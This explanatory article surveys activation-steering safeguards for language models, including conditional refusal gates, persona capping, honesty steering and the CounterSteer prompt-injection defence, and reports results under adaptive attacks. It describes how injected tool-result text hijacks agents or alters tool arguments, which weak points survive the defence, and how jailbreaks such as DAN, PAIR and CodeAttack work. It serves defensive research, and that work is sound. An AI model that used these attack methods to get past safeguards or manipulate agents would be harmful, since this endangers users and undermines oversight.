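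Lee and colleagues' method, conditional activation steering, uses two vectors. The behavior vector v produces refusal. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests, and comes from comparing the activations of whole prompts. The edit is

h′ = h + f · αv

where f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To test the condition, the method projects h onto c, which keeps only the part of h that lies along c, and computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection. If c = (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 4, 0) scores 0.8 and (4, 1, 0) scores about 0.24, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them. Once the condition holds, the hook adds v on every later pass through the model, which covers the rest of the reply.

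This basic formula ignores sign, since (3, −4, 0) also scores 0.8. In practice, Lee and colleagues transform the projection further, and an automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and whether harmful prompts should fall above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search picked layer 7 and a rule that flags scores below 0.048 as harmful. Such a rule is a fitted statistical test that nobody could have derived from a written definition of harm.

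The gate was effective on ordinary requests. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 new harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 harmless ones. Qwen 1.5 Chat's rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% on the harmless ones. The harmful test prompts came from the same 45 categories as the prompts used to build the condition vector, so these results are weak evidence of how the gate would handle unfamiliar kinds of harm.

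Operators can combine conditions, for instance to refuse both hate speech and legal questions. They can also reverse the test, so that a health assistant refuses everything that does not look like a health question. This is closer to access control, which forbids anything not on a list of permitted actions. Lee and colleagues found that reversed rules also refused categories absent from training, including gambling and malware. The rules worked less well when the permitted topic resembled others. A model restricted to legal opinions let more unrelated prompts through than one restricted to hate speech.

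Other designs give the detector a different input or have no explicit detector. A hook can read an MLP's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. *AlphaSteer* has no on-off gate and instead learns an edit that should be close to zero on harmless activations.

### Comparing a prompt with safe versions of itself

A single threshold for all prompts may not reliably separate harmful requests from sensitive but legitimate questions, because their activations may be similar. *NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate standard of comparison for each prompt. The system writes three safe variants that keep the prompt's topic but drop any request for harmful help, for example by asking about risks or lawful alternatives instead. It then compares the model's activation at the prompt's last token with the activations for the variants.

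One measure is the gap between the prompt's component along a safety direction and those of its variants. If the variants' components are 3, 4 and 5 and the prompt's is 1, the gap is 3. A second measure compares angles in the same way, and a third is how widely the four activations are spread. An outlier detector combines these measures, and the system adds fixed rules for suspicious formats and long conversations. The system steers the model toward refusal on flagged prompts or, if they are borderline harmless, toward a safe and useful answer.

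| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attacks not blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.56% | 30.26% |
| Steering without the gate | 23.92% | 33.54% |
| *NeuroArmor* | 1.57% | 22.05% |

Lin and colleagues used 2,416 jailbreak prompts and 2,925 harmless ones. Their attack success rate counts every unblocked reply, even harmless ones, so the starting figure probably overstates the danger. Some results were also weaker than the average. On a separate set of attacks spread over several turns, the success rate fell from 83.67% to 13.83%, and the system still blocked 47.76% of the prompts in the hardest harmless set. Steering isn't the only cause of the improvement, because in long conversations the system also rewrites the text of the next turn.

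### Gates that work token by token

Some designs check every token but change only those whose component along the steering direction is out of range. The best-known example, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), concerns the character that a chat model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models answer questions both normally and as each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the normal, helpful Assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant axis, measures how far a model has drifted from its usual character. Emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature caused drift even without an attack.

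Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the component along the axis:

h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

If v = (0, 1, 0) instead represents a wanted trait, a floor of τ = 5 raises the activation (3, 4, 0) to (3, 5, 0) and leaves (3, 6, 0) unchanged. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the components in their sample of normal and role-playing responses. That floor is close to the average for normal Assistant responses, so the cap probably makes small changes to many ordinary replies too.

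Capping a single layer had little effect. Lu and colleagues capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% cut, roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. The reported reduction may also be overstated, because it is the best result from many settings tried on the same tests.

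The floor also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that floors calibrated in English for Qwen3-32B do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activations in some language fall below the English floor, the cap will keep altering ordinary conversation in that language.

Herbster and colleagues use the boundary from their honesty classifier as the gate. When a token's component ρ along the honesty direction is below the boundary *m*, their first method moves it to a fixed target *s* on the honest side. Their second method reflects it across the boundary, changing ρ to ρ + 2α(*m* − ρ), where α sets the strength. Suppose *m* = 5, *s* = 8 and α = 1. A component of 4 becomes 8 under the first method and 6 under the second. A component of 4.9 also becomes 8 under the first method, but only 5.1 under the second.

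They tested both against a fixed vector on 112 honesty scenarios and 40 emotionally difficult prompts, with a malicious system prompt telling the model to be deceptive or dismissive. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with edits at every token:

| | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
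| Malicious instructions, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Move to target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Reflect across boundary | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

The gated methods gained little or nothing on the target traits, but they generally preserved the model's other abilities better. The fixed vector lowered Llama's performance on all three general tests (AlpacaEval, MMLU and MT-Bench) and caused the most repetition in long conversations, while reflection preserved general ability best. Moving tokens to a target worked nearly as well as reflection in most cases, but it damaged Llama's general performance when steering for honesty. The activations for ordinary, neutral text lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the method made large, unnecessary changes to harmless tokens. Reflection barely moved activations close to the boundary.

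The same honesty vector also worked outside the scenarios it came from. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with reflection. In a version of the game *Among Us*, where impostors must deceive the crew, steering only the impostors raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with reflection. The vector also helped with copies of the model whose weights had since changed. After fine-tuning on risky financial data, one copy scored 46.2% on MASK, and the two methods raised this to 79.4% and 74.6%. In all these tests, the dishonesty came from instructions, incentives or training that weren't designed with the steering in mind, and it would be much harder to defend against someone who knows where the boundary is.

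## Can hostile text get past a steering safeguard?

Yes, although a well-built safeguard makes it much harder. The most detailed evidence concerns CounterSteer, the defence against prompt injection that Russinovich developed at Microsoft Azure. He set out what an attacker could know and do, then attacked his own defence with that knowledge. None of the closely related defences he reviewed had faced such an attacker in tests on agents. (*BarrierSteer* did face an adaptive jailbreak attack, with very different results on different models.)

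### Why fixed tests overstate security

Developers often test a defence on known attacks that predate it and were usually meant to beat some other model. A real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try something else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence and run with plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one model fine-tuned to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% on a fixed test to 96% with the tailored attack. None of the 12 defences used steering. The most similar, Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to redirect its harmful internal representations, failed every time.

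People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every defence in it. On a subset of the challenges, the contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for an automated search. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in an experiment never proves that it is robust.

An attacker can get past a defence without knowing which one it faces. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that learns only how many of its attempts worked. A language model uses that count to revise the attack, six times in all. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.

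Russinovich had a similar problem when choosing between designs. One variant of CounterSteer beat the final version in every comparison on his development data, including one in which attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against the variant and 12.6% against the final version. On held-out test data, the order reversed, with 16.7% for the variant and 4.2% for the final version, and he rejected the variant. That test used only 24 samples, so the exact rates mean little. But he had picked the variant using the same kind of attacks he then scored it on, and a developer without separate test data would have deployed it.

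### Finding a direction that controls obedience

CounterSteer is based on the hypothesis that when a model will obey a hidden instruction, its activations over that text differ in a simple way from its activations over ordinary data. Russinovich looks for this difference separately in each model.

One experiment hides instructions in tool results and varies how much authority they claim, the voice they use, the action they request and whether the user has told the agent to obey the document. It tests gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 24 samples in 24 versions each, for a total of 576 episodes. The model obeys some versions and ignores others. The method averages the activations over the tokens of each hidden instruction, then subtracts the average for episodes with the same sample and the same user permission, so that the document's topic doesn't affect the result. The candidate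 direction at each layer is the difference between the means for obeyed and ignored instructions.

Two checks rank the candidates. The first tests whether separate parts of the data produce similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 as the reference point. The second tests whether the direction separates obeyed from ignored instructions at a level of claimed authority that he left out of the fit. He scores this with AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen obeyed case above a randomly chosen ignored one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and his reference point is 0.65. He did not apply these checks strictly and kept a direction for the model GLM-4.5-Air whose similarity was only 0.31 to 0.33, because it passed the later tests.

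The next step, the causal test, weeds out directions that predict obedience without controlling it. With one candidate that Russinovich rejected, the attack success rate was 29.9% in one arm of the test and 30.3% in the other. The blog post *steering role confusion* (Zhang, Lee and Park, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which steering with directions taken from probes did not significantly change attack success.

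Subtracting the directions he kept made all five models he tested obey injected instructions less often. Adding them made four of the models obey more often, with the rate on GLM-4.5-Air, for instance, rising from 62% to 83%. The fifth, Gemma-4-31B, already obeyed every injected instruction in that test, so its rate could not rise.

It is less certain how much of the protection comes from the particular direction, because pushing activations hard in any direction can disrupt an attack. In one comparison on gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a random direction of matched strength. Russinovich tried only six random directions, too few for the difference to reach conventional statistical significance.

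### Why it edits every tool-result token

At each chosen layer, CounterSteer replaces the activation *h* of every tool-result token with

h′ = ‖h‖ (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here *d* is the fitted direction and σ is the standard deviation of the components along *d* in the fitting data, so the dose α is measured in standard deviations. For gpt-oss-20b, the dose is 8.06, at layers 12, 16 and 20. For Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the dose is 12, at layers 8, 20 and 32.

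A safeguard that edits the activations at every token in a tool result doesn't rely on a detector that an attacker could fool. Editing during prefill also changes the cached computations that the model uses throughout its reply. Russinovich also tried steering while the model wrote its reply, but that didn't help.

An attacker can still aim for text that the edit affects too little. On gpt-oss-20b, protection grew gradually with the steering dose, and there was no dose above which attacks stopped working. In one series of tests, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.5% with no steering to 31.1% at a dose of 3, 14.7% at 5.5 and 8.5% at 8.06. Very weak steering may be worse than none. On one set of 52 samples, attacks succeeded 80.8% of the time without steering and 92.3% at a dose of 0.5.

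### What the attacker may know

Russinovich assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights, the algorithm, the steered layers and token positions, the dose and the fitting samples. He assumes the attacker also knows the vectors, since he publishes them. This follows a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

The attacker has much narrower access, controlling only tool results. The safeguard doesn't protect against text that a user copies from a poisoned web page into their own message. The attacker succeeds by getting the agent to call a tool they chose, or by putting content of their choice into an argument of a call the user wanted. An argument is a value passed to a tool, such as the recipient of an email. Russinovich also records cases where injected text leaks into another legitimate call, but he doesn't count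 these as successes.

### Results on fixed attacks

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. Russinovich tested every model on the same 180 of its 629 combinations of task and attack. The benchmark's code, not a language model, checks whether the attacker's task was completed.

| Model | Compromised without defence | Compromised with CounterSteer | 95% confidence interval with CounterSteer |
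|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 4.8–12.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 4.3–12.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 0.1–3.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 3.0–9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.7–9.2% |

The first interval is calculated from Russinovich's counts using his usual formula, the Wilson interval. The steered models kept 93 to 100% of their normal performance on ordinary tasks but did worse on some other tests.

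The compromise rates are lower bounds, because the checker records no compromise if a model runs out of tokens while carrying out the attacker's request. Llama's starting rate may be low partly because the model can barely use its tools, which makes it hard to misuse. It completed only 13 to 15 of 56 ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, a harder and more open-ended benchmark, the compromise rate fell from 39.3% to 3.1% for gpt-oss-20b, from 48.2% to 2.1% for Qwen3-30B and from 15.6% to 6.7% for GLM-4.5-Air.

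Russinovich also built his own shorter tests to score the attacker's two goals separately. On web pages, attempts to make the two most heavily tested models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, call the wrong tool succeeded 98.1% of the time without the defence. With it, none of 52 attempts succeeded on either model, though the confidence interval runs up to 6.9%. The success rate for changing an argument fell from 96.2% to 13.5% on gpt-oss-20b (interval 6.7–25.3%) and from 100% to 17.3% on Qwen3-30B (9.4–29.7%). Twelve of the 52 argument samples were nearly identical to attack templates he had used in development. He kept them in and found no sign that they had improved the results.

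In one exception to the general pattern, CounterSteer reduced the success rate of a set of wrong-tool attacks only from 94.8% to 78.1% when GLM-4.5-Air worked over several turns. Russinovich confirmed that the edit was running on the injected text, and he calls this failure an open boundary. A good score on AgentDojo therefore doesn't guarantee protection against the same type of attack in another setting, even on the same model.

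### Results against attackers who adapt

The next table lists the adaptive attacks and a replay of attacks from a public contest. The model is gpt-oss-20b unless the row names another. A sample that allowed many attempts counts as a successful attack if any attempt worked.

| Attack | What the attacker knew | Budget | Success without defence | Success with CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoDojo* | How often earlier versions worked | Six revisions for each of 36 targets | 67.3% | 17.5% |
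| *AutoDojo*, Qwen3-30B | The same | The same | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| *AutoDojo*, Llama-3.1-8B | The same | The same | 37.7% | 30.7% |
| Search for a wrong tool call | The defence's design and the agent's output | 24 attempts on each of 18 samples | Not measured | 3 of 18 (5.8–39.2%) |
| Search for a changed argument | The defence's design and the agent's output | 24 attempts on each of 18 samples | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 (49.1–87.5%) |
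| Gradient attack on a rebuilt copy | The weights and the recipe | 250 optimisation steps | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 (0–24.2%) |
| Gradient attack with the real vector | The weights, exact vector and dose | 500 optimisation steps | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 (1.1–13.0%) |
| Replay of contest attacks | Nothing about CounterSteer | 2,052 episodes, no adaptation | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 (0–0.2%) |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the defence. *AutoDojo* adapts to the live agent, and CounterSteer cut its success to about a quarter on both models. Most of the remaining success came from *AutoDojo*'s initial attacks rather than its revisions. On gpt-oss-20b, the initial attacks already achieved 14.7%, and six rounds of revision added only 2.8 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the steered agent was compromised almost as often as the unsteered one. Russinovich attributes this to a starting rate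 too low to separate defences, but that rate, 37.7%, is higher than the undefended AgentDojo rates of three of the models in the earlier table.

The most informed attacker, who had the exact vector, succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases. This is good evidence that CounterSteer doesn't depend on keeping its vector secret. It is weaker evidence that an informed attacker would fail, because the optimiser was poor. On the undefended model, its optimised attacks worked in 22 of 52 cases, while the plain injections it started from worked in 26. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that search over text directly. In Russinovich's own experiments, searching over text found far more weaknesses than the gradient method did.

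He also tried to change arguments using gradients and the exact vector, and succeeded in at most 1 of 52 cases. He doesn't present this as evidence of robustness, because his first method targeted a point in the reply where no real compromise had occurred, and his second mostly failed to converge. A gradient attack on Qwen3-30B also failed in all 16 samples, but with so few samples the true success rate could be as high as 21%.

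Another attack targeted the edit's formula. Subtracting a fixed amount changes the direction of longer activations less, so text that lengthened them would weaken the defence. Russinovich, who knew the formula, tried 14 ways of producing such text. None lengthened the activations that mattered by more than 0.6%, and attack success did not change. A 25% increase in length would have raised the success rate of argument attacks from 9.6% to 59.6%.

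Most of the contest attacks were no threat to this model, so the test is smaller than it looks. The contest, LLMail-Inject, drew 461,640 submissions aimed at other models and defences. Russinovich replayed the 2,018 different texts that had fully succeeded there, some of them at more than one level of the contest, which made 2,052 episodes. Only 128 of those episodes succeeded against the undefended gpt-oss-20b, so only those 128 are informative about the defence. CounterSteer stopped all of them, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% on attacks of that kind, none of which were written to beat CounterSteer.

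Russinovich lists what remains untested: *AutoDojo* with more than six revisions, a live contest between people, and text written to minimize its component along the steering direction. He ran no adaptive attacks on Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.5-Air, so Gemma's 0.6%, the lowest rate in the study, applies only to fixed attacks. For comparison with the six-revision limit, one method used by Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 32 sessions of five rounds each for every sample.

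### Three ways to misuse an agent

Russinovich explains the pattern by asking where the model's compliance is determined. For example, a user might ask an email agent to read a supplier's message and send the invoice total to the company's accountant.

In a tool hijack, the supplier's message contains an instruction to do an unrelated task, such as forwarding the inbox to a stranger. The model seems to adopt this instruction while reading the message. The edit acts on the same tokens as the model reads them and stops most of these attacks.

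In parameter manipulation, the agent calls the right tool with a wrong argument, such as when it sends the email the user wanted to an address the attacker supplied. CounterSteer reduces these attacks but is far from eliminating them, as the 13 of 18 samples show. The vector was fitted on instructions that claim various degrees of authority, and mild wording that claims very little can get past it. Steering cut the success rate of attacks that claimed authority by 65 to 79%, but that of plain attacks by only 34%.

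A stricter scoring rule makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. If an attack counts only when the agent delivers the attacker's exact text, the search succeeded on 1 of 18 samples instead of 13. But by that rule it succeeded on only 3 of 18 against the undefended model, so the rule misses most of the harm the attacks do.

In the last category, delegated authority, the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, and an attacker has added something to the document. Russinovich excludes these cases and leaves them to systems that track where each instruction or value came from.

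The exclusion covers 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases, in which the user's own request hands authority to a document. All 14 attacks that succeeded against the defended gpt-oss-20b were among those 36. In the other cases, the defence cut successful attacks from 55 of 141 to zero, with a confidence interval up to 2.7%. Russinovich thought of this division after looking at the failures, which is a reason for caution, but he then sorted the cases by the user's request alone and applied the same rule to the undefended model. The defence also helped somewhat in the 36 excluded cases, where successful attacks fell from 29 to 14.

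A study of how models confuse data with instructions can fairly exclude delegated authority, where the user lets outside content determine the action, but an operator can't, because people use agents largely to avoid spelling out each step. Ma and colleagues independently found the same weakness when they sorted tasks by how much the user had left open. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content determine the action, against 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups with more precise requests. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, where users often tell the agent to pay whatever a document says they owe, the adaptive attacker still succeeded 45.8% of the time against CounterSteer. Such an attack can consist of false data and contain no instructions. Russinovich notes that nobody has measured how much of the real problem falls into each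 of his three categories.

### Where the model settles on a changed argument

To find out why changed arguments get through, Russinovich trained linear probes to predict from gpt-oss-20b's activations whether an attack would succeed. He tested the probes at several points between when the model read the attack and when it wrote the argument.

| Where the probe reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| The injected text | 0.527 |
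| The end of the prompt, and the tokens before the reply begins | 0.447–0.526 |
| The point where the model writes the argument | 0.824–0.903 |

The probes did little better than guessing on the injected text once the style of wording was held constant. They became accurate only as the model wrote the argument. In its replies, the model quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning, later adopts it, and writes the attacker's value a median of about 1,300 characters into the reply. By then the harmful content is in the model's own words, which CounterSteer never edits directly.

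Russinovich moved the edit to where the probes work, steering every token of the reply at the highest strength that still let the agent act. On 65 new samples, 4 attacks succeeded with the extra steering and 5 without it, and the adaptive search still found successful attacks on 11 of 18 samples. A probe that works well late in the process may only be detecting a decision the model has already made.

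These probes could detect only linear patterns in the places Russinovich checked, so a more complex trace of the decision might exist earlier. The same search succeeded on 1 of 18 samples against a fine-tuned model, so training can reduce the weakness, though that model had trained on the same styles of attack. Russinovich advises combining CounterSteer with controls on where argument values come from.

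He also tested attacks designed to pass through the model's own text, and the results were inconclusive. The attacks never worked across separate turns, even on the undefended model. They worked within a single turn in 3 of 24 cases without the defence and in none with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The defence did stop the model from quoting the injected instruction in its reasoning, which happened in 7 of 24 cases without the defence and in none with it.

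### What repetition does to a small failure rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguard, the probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, which rises to over 99% after 5,000 attempts. Whether a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts is good enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

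Real attempts are rarely independent, so an average success rate can overstate how much repetition helps. In CounterSteer's search for wrong tool calls, attempts worked 0.7% of the time on average. If they were independent, 24 attempts would crack 15% of samples, and the search cracked 3 of 18, or 17%. In its search for changed arguments, attempts worked 30.3% of the time on average. Independent attempts at that rate would crack practically every sample, but 5 of the 18 withstood all 24. The difference arose because some samples were easy to crack and others were very hard.

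*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by treating the chance of success as unknown and using a beta-binomial distribution, which allows it to vary. The paper also notes that an attacker can repeat the same prompt, since a model can respond differently each time. The simple formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

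Failure rates this small are hard to rule out by testing. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, a tester would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. Most of the results above are based on between 12 and 180 cases.

Prompt injection also makes attempts hard to count or limit. A service can block a user who keeps sending jailbreaks, but someone who plants an instruction on a popular web page makes a new attempt every time an agent reads it. Ma and colleagues point out that such an attacker can easily count the payments that arrive, though they may never learn how many attempts failed.

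## Does steering reach every behaviour that matters?

An operator can make a steering hook run on every request, but the edit may still fail to control some of the decisions a policy covers. Even without an attacker, a steering vector has little effect on some inputs and shifts the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on others. A steering safeguard can therefore meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism "must always be invoked" in the sense that the hook always runs, without meeting it in the sense that the edit controls every decision the policy covers.

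### Running every time and deciding every time

Steering reaches every behaviour in the first sense only if the hook runs on every forward pass (one trip through the model's layers). Engineers can ensure this if every copy of the server loads the plug-in, every backup model has its own tested vector, and no internal route skips the steered software.

Developers of ordinary monitors do similar work. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate for AI agents. Its guarantee, like that of other monitors, holds only if every operation with outside effects waits for the gate to release it. To make that true, the developers put the gate at the one point where the agent framework calls tools, scan the code for calls that go around it, and have the operating system block network connections to any other address. *Kairos* instead isolates the agent so that it can reach the outside only through the monitor.

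In the second sense, the mechanism must govern every decision the policy covers. An ordinary monitor does this just by running, because an action it denies doesn't happen. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, where a system observes an event and evaluates the policy, from enforcement, where it blocks or changes the event. A steering edit changes the activations every time it runs, but the later layers still determine the outcome.

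Suppose a model is choosing between a token that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Let *m(x)* be the refusal logit minus the compliance logit for input *x*, and let Δ(*x*) be the change that the edit causes:

m′(x) = m(x) + Δ(x)

If the software picks the more likely of the two tokens, the model refuses only when m′(x) is above zero. For an input with m(x) = −3, a shift of +5 produces a refusal, but a shift of +2 does not, and a shift of −1 makes compliance even more likely. The hook guarantees that the edit takes place, but not the size or sign of Δ(x), which depend on the rest of the input.

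### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured this shift separately for each input. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single trait or attitude, and steered Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B toward the answers that showed it. For each question, they recorded the logit difference between the two answers at seven steering strengths and fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer, which they call anti-steerability. For several traits, almost half the questions were anti-steerable, a pattern hidden by the averages that previous studies had mostly reported.

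The format of the questions caused some of this variation. The vectors worked better with some answer labels than with others, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that the target answer was equally often A or B, and equally often Yes or No. The labels that worked better differed from trait to trait. For many traits, most of the variation remained unexplained.

They also tested the vectors under prompts that differed from the training prompts, such as a system prompt or user message urging the model toward or away from the trait. The vectors often still worked, but less well on average, especially on Qwen. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a weakness in a safeguard, whose purpose is to change what the model would otherwise do.

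Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 such datasets on Llama-2-7B, with seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, but steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset.

Braun and colleagues explain this by how well the training examples agree. If one pair of activations differs by (0, 4, 0) and another by (0, 2, 0), the average difference is (0, 3, 0), which points the same way as both. If the differences are (3, 1, 0) and (−3, 1, 0), the average is (0, 1, 0), which is about 72 degrees from each and represents neither pair well. They found larger effects and fewer reversals where the individual differences agreed with the average.

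The model gives the same answer if the logit difference falls from 5 to 4, so these results don't mean that a third of steered answers are wrong. Both studies steered a single layer of models that are now old, and few of the traits resemble a security policy. Steering is far more reliable for a behaviour at the 3% end than for one at the 50% end, but even 3% is too much for complete mediation.

Later work has looked for signs that steering will fail. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts into four types. The most common type, which accounts for 30 to 90% of failures depending on the model family, consists of prompts whose activations have a negative component along the steering direction. The paper attributes these failures to the model not representing the concept for those prompts, rather than to a fault in the steering method. Either way, the operator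 doesn't get the intended edit. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that a vector tends to work better when the two sets of training activations are well separated. Developers could use this to reject weak vectors early, but a good score for a whole dataset doesn't identify the individual inputs that will fail.

Another response is to choose a steering direction to suit each input. *IDEEA* (2026) does this by dividing the training activations into clusters, each with its own direction. On most of the models tested, this avoided a failure in which fixed vectors pushed the model into generic refusals. A steering method that works on one model also may not work on another. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful worked on Gemma-3 12B but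 had no effect on Qwen-3.5 9B.

### No single dose suits every prompt

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* reports the largest recent test, covering 1.42 million steered replies from three small models. The test combined 150 target behaviours with 50 prompts, two ways of computing the steering vector and many steering strengths. A language model judged whether each reply showed the behaviour and still answered the prompt coherently. The test excluded cases in which the unsteered model already showed the behaviour.

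| Kind of behavior | Example | Success rate, by model and method |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Respond in uppercase | 6.9–14.7% |
| Conversational moves | Ask a clarifying question | 13.2–29.8% |
| Persona and topic | Speak as a caring peer | 12.7–27.0% |

These rates are low partly because they average over every dose tried, including many that were far too weak or too strong. As the dose rose, fewer replies lacked the behavior but more became incoherent, so success peaked at an intermediate dose. The best dose and the range of doses that worked well varied greatly between behaviors and somewhat less between prompts. An operator who uses one fixed dose will probably steer some inputs too weakly and others too strongly.

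Steering was least successful on surface form, such as uppercase text, which a few lines of code can check every time.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the activations at the first few tokens of the reply. For vectors made from averages, its macro-F1, which weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.8 for familiar behaviors and 0.72 for new ones. It detected at least 87% of oversteered replies but misclassified 20 to 37% of successes as understeered. When the system used the classifier to rank doses for each prompt and tried up to 20 of them, it found a working dose about 98% as often as it did by trying every dose, while generating about 11% as much text. An operator could use such a predictor to adjust the dose or raise an alarm. The search still relied on a judge to confirm success, so a safeguard built this way would also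 need an output check.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A safeguard against dangerous requests often depends on the model recognising the harm and then refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that harmfulness and refusal have different directions in activation space. The researchers found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

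To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answered "No", but it switched to "Certainly" when they steered it along the harmfulness direction. When they steered it along the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No", so its judgment of the request had not changed.

A reader of the researchers' blog post objected that answering "No" is still answering the question, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal in this test. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, eliciting words that models use to refuse but whose meaning depends on the context. If so, a refusal vector could push an agent toward saying "No" or "Sorry" without reliably stopping it from acting.

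Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, used another method to separate the two directions in Llama (8 billion parameters), Mistral and Qwen (7 billion each). They found the recognition direction by comparing harmful with harmless prompts while the attention components most responsible for refusal were switched off. Comparing runs with those components on and off gave the refusal direction. In early layers the two directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In deep layers their similarity was about that of two random directions, so a change in one need not affect the other.

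Wu and colleagues also steered the models along the recognition direction on 100 ambiguous prompts. When the models interpreted a prompt as harmful, Mistral and Qwen refused more than 93% of the time. Llama refused only 9.5% of the time and otherwise wrote harmful content with a warning. A safeguard that makes a model more alert to harm could therefore work well on one model and mostly add warnings on another.

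Jailbreaks exploit this separation in different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of successful attack.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals while the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
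| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both present but weaker |

A gate that checks the prompt for the harm signal would probably miss the second and third attacks. The PAIR result also gives reason to doubt always-on edits, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. However, a steering edit could make that signal much stronger. In all three attacks, the model showed some recognition of the harm while writing the reply, but by then it had committed to answering.

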